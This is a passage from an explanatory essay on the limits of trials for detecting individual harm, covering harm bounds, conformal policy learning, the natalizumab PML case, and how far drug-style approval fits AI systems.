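The shares in the second column follow from the two recovery rates. For example, the top and third rows must add up to 50% because together they contain everyone who recovers without the drug. The share h must lie between 0 and 40%, because patients harmed in this sense are among the 40% who fail to recover on the drug. The two right-hand columns describe very different drugs, but a trial of any size would give the same results for both.

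For a recovery rate of p₀ without the drug and p₁ with it, the limits are

> max( 0, p₀ − p₁ ) ≤ h ≤ min( p₀, 1 − p₁ )

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, generalizes these limits and proves that they are the tightest the data allow. Kallus writes that even a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

The range can be wider still for continuous outcomes, such as a symptom score. Fan and Park (2010) explain in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* that a randomized trial shows the distribution of outcomes with treatment and the distribution without it, but not how each person's two outcomes are paired. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a drug improves the average by half a standard deviation. Under the formulas they use, between 0 and about 80% of patients could end up worse off. Near the upper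 limit, most patients would get slightly worse and a minority would improve a great deal.

Such extremes are often biologically implausible. In the 40% case, the drug would have to change the outcome for 90% of patients, curing 50% and preventing the recovery of 40%. A pharmacologist might have good reasons to dismiss this, but they would have to come from something other than the trial's recovery rates.

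### What patients' characteristics can reveal

Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose that half of the patients carry some genetic marker. The table shows two possible markers, both consistent with overall recovery rates of 50% and 60%:

| Group | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug | Share the drug could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A, carriers | 5% | 25% | 0–5% |
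| Marker A, others | 95% | 95% | 0–5% |
| Marker B, carriers | 10% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Marker B, others | 90% | 30% | 60–70% |

If the trial recorded marker A, the drug could harm at most 5% of all patients. If it recorded marker B, the drug must harm between 30% and 40% of them. If doctors then gave the drug only to carriers of marker B, it could harm at most 5% of all patients.

Some uncertainty nearly always remains. Kallus proves that data can determine the exact share of patients harmed only if, among patients with the same characteristics, at least one of the treatments always has the same outcome. For instance, if nobody recovers from a disease without the drug, the drug can't prevent a recovery. When each group gets whatever works best for it on average, it is always possible that this policy harms nobody, but the data can't prove it outside these special cases.

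### Limiting the chance of harm to the next person

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use characteristics of this kind to decide whom to treat. Their method, Conformal Policy Learning (CPL), limits the probability that the next person both receives the treatment and does worse because of it:

> Pr( next person treated, and outcome worse than without treatment ) ≤ α

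In a trial that gave each person an even chance of treatment, it works as follows:

1. Use part of the trial data to predict each person's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment. Set the other participants aside for calibration.
2. Mark a calibration participant as "possibly harmed" if he or she received the treatment and had a bad outcome, or went without it and had a good one.
3. For each kind of person, keep only the trial group, treated or untreated, in which the models predict fewer such marks.
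4. Give everyone a score that compares the predicted benefit with the greatest harm that the predictions allow.
5. Count the possibly harmed participants whose scores are at least as good as the new person's. Add one, and divide by the number of calibration participants plus one.
6. Treat the new person if the result is at most α and the predicted benefit is positive.

With 999 calibration participants and α = 2.5%, CPL treats the new person if no more than 24 possibly harmed participants have scores at least as good as that person's.

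Anyone the treatment would harm gets a mark in either group of the trial, because they would do badly with the treatment and well without it. Many others also get a mark, so the marks overcount the people harmed. As in other conformal methods, the limit comes from the new person's rank among comparable people, so it holds even if the prediction models are poor. Poor models only make CPL treat fewer people, or the wrong ones.

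The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The outcome is binary, such as recovered or not recovered.
- One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and everyone who gets the treatment gets the same version of it.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment doesn't depend on how they would have responded. A randomized trial ensures this.
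- The new person comes from the same population as the participants.
- The researchers know each participant's probability of treatment. If they have to estimate it, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if their model of either the treatment decisions or the outcomes is accurate.

In simulations where both of these models were wrong, the harm rate could exceed its limit, though only moderately.

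CPL's guarantee holds on average, and it limits the probability that a person is both treated and harmed, not the share of treated people who are harmed. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 2.5% of people would satisfy a 2.5% limit even if the treatment harmed everyone who received it.

A cautious rule can leave most patients untreated when their characteristics don't help predict how they will respond. For the drug with recovery rates of 50% and 60%, a rule based on no other information about the patients would have to allow for harm to up to 40% of them. A 2.5% limit on harm would then permit treatment of only about 6% of patients (0.025/0.4).

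Jin and Egami tested CPL on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted an outcome as good if the person's belief score was below 50 afterwards. Among the 667 participants held back for testing, 27% of those who had the persuasive conversation had a good outcome, compared with 10% of those who had a neutral one. Based on these two rates alone, treating everyone could harm as many as 10% of people. Using information such as age, education and trust in AI lowered this estimated upper limit to 3.9%. When CPL was set to limit harm to 2.5%, it treated 605 of the 667, and the estimated upper limit on harm was 2.5%. About 25% of people would have had a good outcome under this policy.

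The extra protection therefore had only a small downside, but the evidence for the protection is weak. The two harm estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so a difference of 1.4 points could be due to chance. The guarantee doesn't depend on these estimates because it comes from the proof.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) offers a two-level guarantee for a related problem. It studies programs that recommend an action from medical images, and counts it as harm if a patient with a severe disease is sent to routine follow-up. Records that include the diagnosis show this harm directly, without guessing what would have happened under a different action. With 95% confidence over the calibration data, every certified harm rate is within its limit.

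On a set of skin images, the method certified a harm rate of at most 5% for severe cases as a whole but not for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with only 42 cases in the calibration data. The program made no errors on those 42 cases, but the upper bound on the harm rate was 21.6% after a correction for testing many policies and groups. Without the correction, the bound would still have been 6.9%. Li and Yu state that their certificates describe policies or subgroups, "not individual risk".

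### When the population is one patient's days

The 2019 insulin study by Thomas and colleagues averages over the days of one simulated patient, so the same limits on h apply to days instead of patients. New dosing constants could prevent low blood sugar on some days and cause it on others, and ordinary records wouldn't show which days would have gone differently with other constants.

The same patient lives through all the days being averaged, so if the new constants prevent two bad days for every one they cause, that patient is better off. In a drug trial, by contrast, one patient may benefit while another is only harmed. An average over a patient's own days therefore comes much closer to describing individual risk than an average over a population does.

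Doctors can use a similar tool, the *n-of-1 trial*, in which a single patient alternates between treatments in random order. It suits stable conditions and treatments whose effects wear off quickly. It can't test an operation or a cure, and it gives little protection against a rare catastrophe because later benefits can't make up for a death.

In a simulator, unlike in a trial, researchers could run the same day twice, with the same meals and random numbers but different dosing constants, and count the days on which the new constants did worse. The count would be only as accurate as the simulator. Thomas and colleagues present the study as a proof of principle and caution that it doesn't imply anyone should use the learned policies on real patients as they are.

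### A rare harm found after approval

The harms discussed so far are common enough to affect a trial's results, but rarer ones may not appear in a trial at all. The FDA acknowledges that a trial can be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe. Under an international guideline from 1995, which the agency still cites, 100 patients treated for a year is acceptable for many long-term drugs. By the rule of three, if none of those patients suffers a given harm, its yearly rate could still be 3%.

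The FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004 on the basis of one-year results from two trials, in which about 1,200 patients took the drug. It reduced relapses by about two thirds compared with a placebo. Three months later, the manufacturers suspended sales because two patients in one of the trials, which was still running, had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and one of them had died. PML is a brain infection that often kills or disables.

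In 2006, Tarek Yousry and colleagues reported on 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They confirmed three cases of PML, about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment. Even if all 1,200 patients in the original trials had faced this full risk, there would have been a 30% chance of seeing no case. In fact, the risk was lower early in treatment, so a one-year trial was even less likely to reveal it.

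Natalizumab returned to the market in June 2006 because, for many patients, the benefit still seemed worth the risk. The new label advised against combining the drug with others that weaken the immune system. Patients had to enroll in a program that explained the danger of PML, and doctors had to monitor them and report any infections. In 2012, Gary Bloomgren and colleagues reported 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000.

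The risk varied widely around that average. Among patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, the estimated rate was at most 0.09 per 1,000. Among those who had the antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had used natalizumab for more than two years, it was about 11 per 1,000. Doctors could therefore use a blood test to identify many patients whose risk was far below average, and others whose risk was several times higher than average. No confirmatory trial of ordinary size could have measured these differences.

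Researchers could identify the harm so clearly because people with multiple sclerosis almost never develop PML without such drugs. This is the special case in Kallus's theorem where the outcome without treatment is practically certain, so nearly every case of PML counts as harm from the drug. If natalizumab had instead caused a few extra heart attacks, they would have been much harder to notice, and no one could have said which patients would have had one anyway.

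To protect individuals, medicine relies on subgroup analysis, labels, informed consent, continued surveillance and the power to withdraw a drug, as well as on the trial's error rate. Each has limits. Estimates for small subgroups are imprecise. The FDA describes a Bayesian method that makes them more precise by pulling them toward the overall average, but this could hide a group that responds differently. Surveillance finds a rare harm only after it has happened to someone. Prasad and Makary concede that even under the two-trial default, the FDA approved numerous products that later proved unsafe or ineffective.

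### Drug approval as a model for AI

Several writers have proposed a similar process for AI systems. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

The comparison works best when an AI system acts on one person at a time, because researchers can then decide at random who gets to use it. Jin and Egami cite experiments of this kind in which AI assistance made skilled consultants less productive on a difficult task and harmed the learning of high-school math students. A trial before release could detect such effects, though it would have the same problem of averages as a drug trial.

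Drug-style approval is a worse fit for the most advanced general-purpose models. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell point out that it is hard to define the product a regulator would approve, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and that the risks can spread to people who don't use the system. Unlike patients who consent to a drug's side effects, these people cannot choose whether to accept the risks.

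AI systems also change more often than drugs do. A drug keeps its formula after approval, so data on early patients remain relevant to later ones. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and the evidence then comes from a version no longer in use. Testing each version only against the last would also risk bio-creep.

Another difference is that copies of one AI model can share a fault, because they respond in much the same way to the same input. Patients' bodies vary, so a drug that harms one person in 10,000 usually does so in scattered cases over months or years, which gives regulators time to react. If a model handles a billion requests a day and an update introduces a fault that affects one request in a million, there will be about 1,000 failures on the first day. A company can withdraw an online model within minutes, much faster than pharmacies can clear their shelves, but it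 can't withdraw a model whose files people have already downloaded.

Adversaries are probably the hardest problem for the analogy. Nobody selects patients to make a drug fail, so the rate of harm in a well-run trial is a reasonable guide to the rate in practice. But attackers look for inputs that make an AI system fail, and they can share what they find. A harmful response that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations may occur nearly every time for someone who knows the right prompt. Testing a larger random sample of ordinary conversations would give a more precise estimate of the first rate but almost no information about the second.
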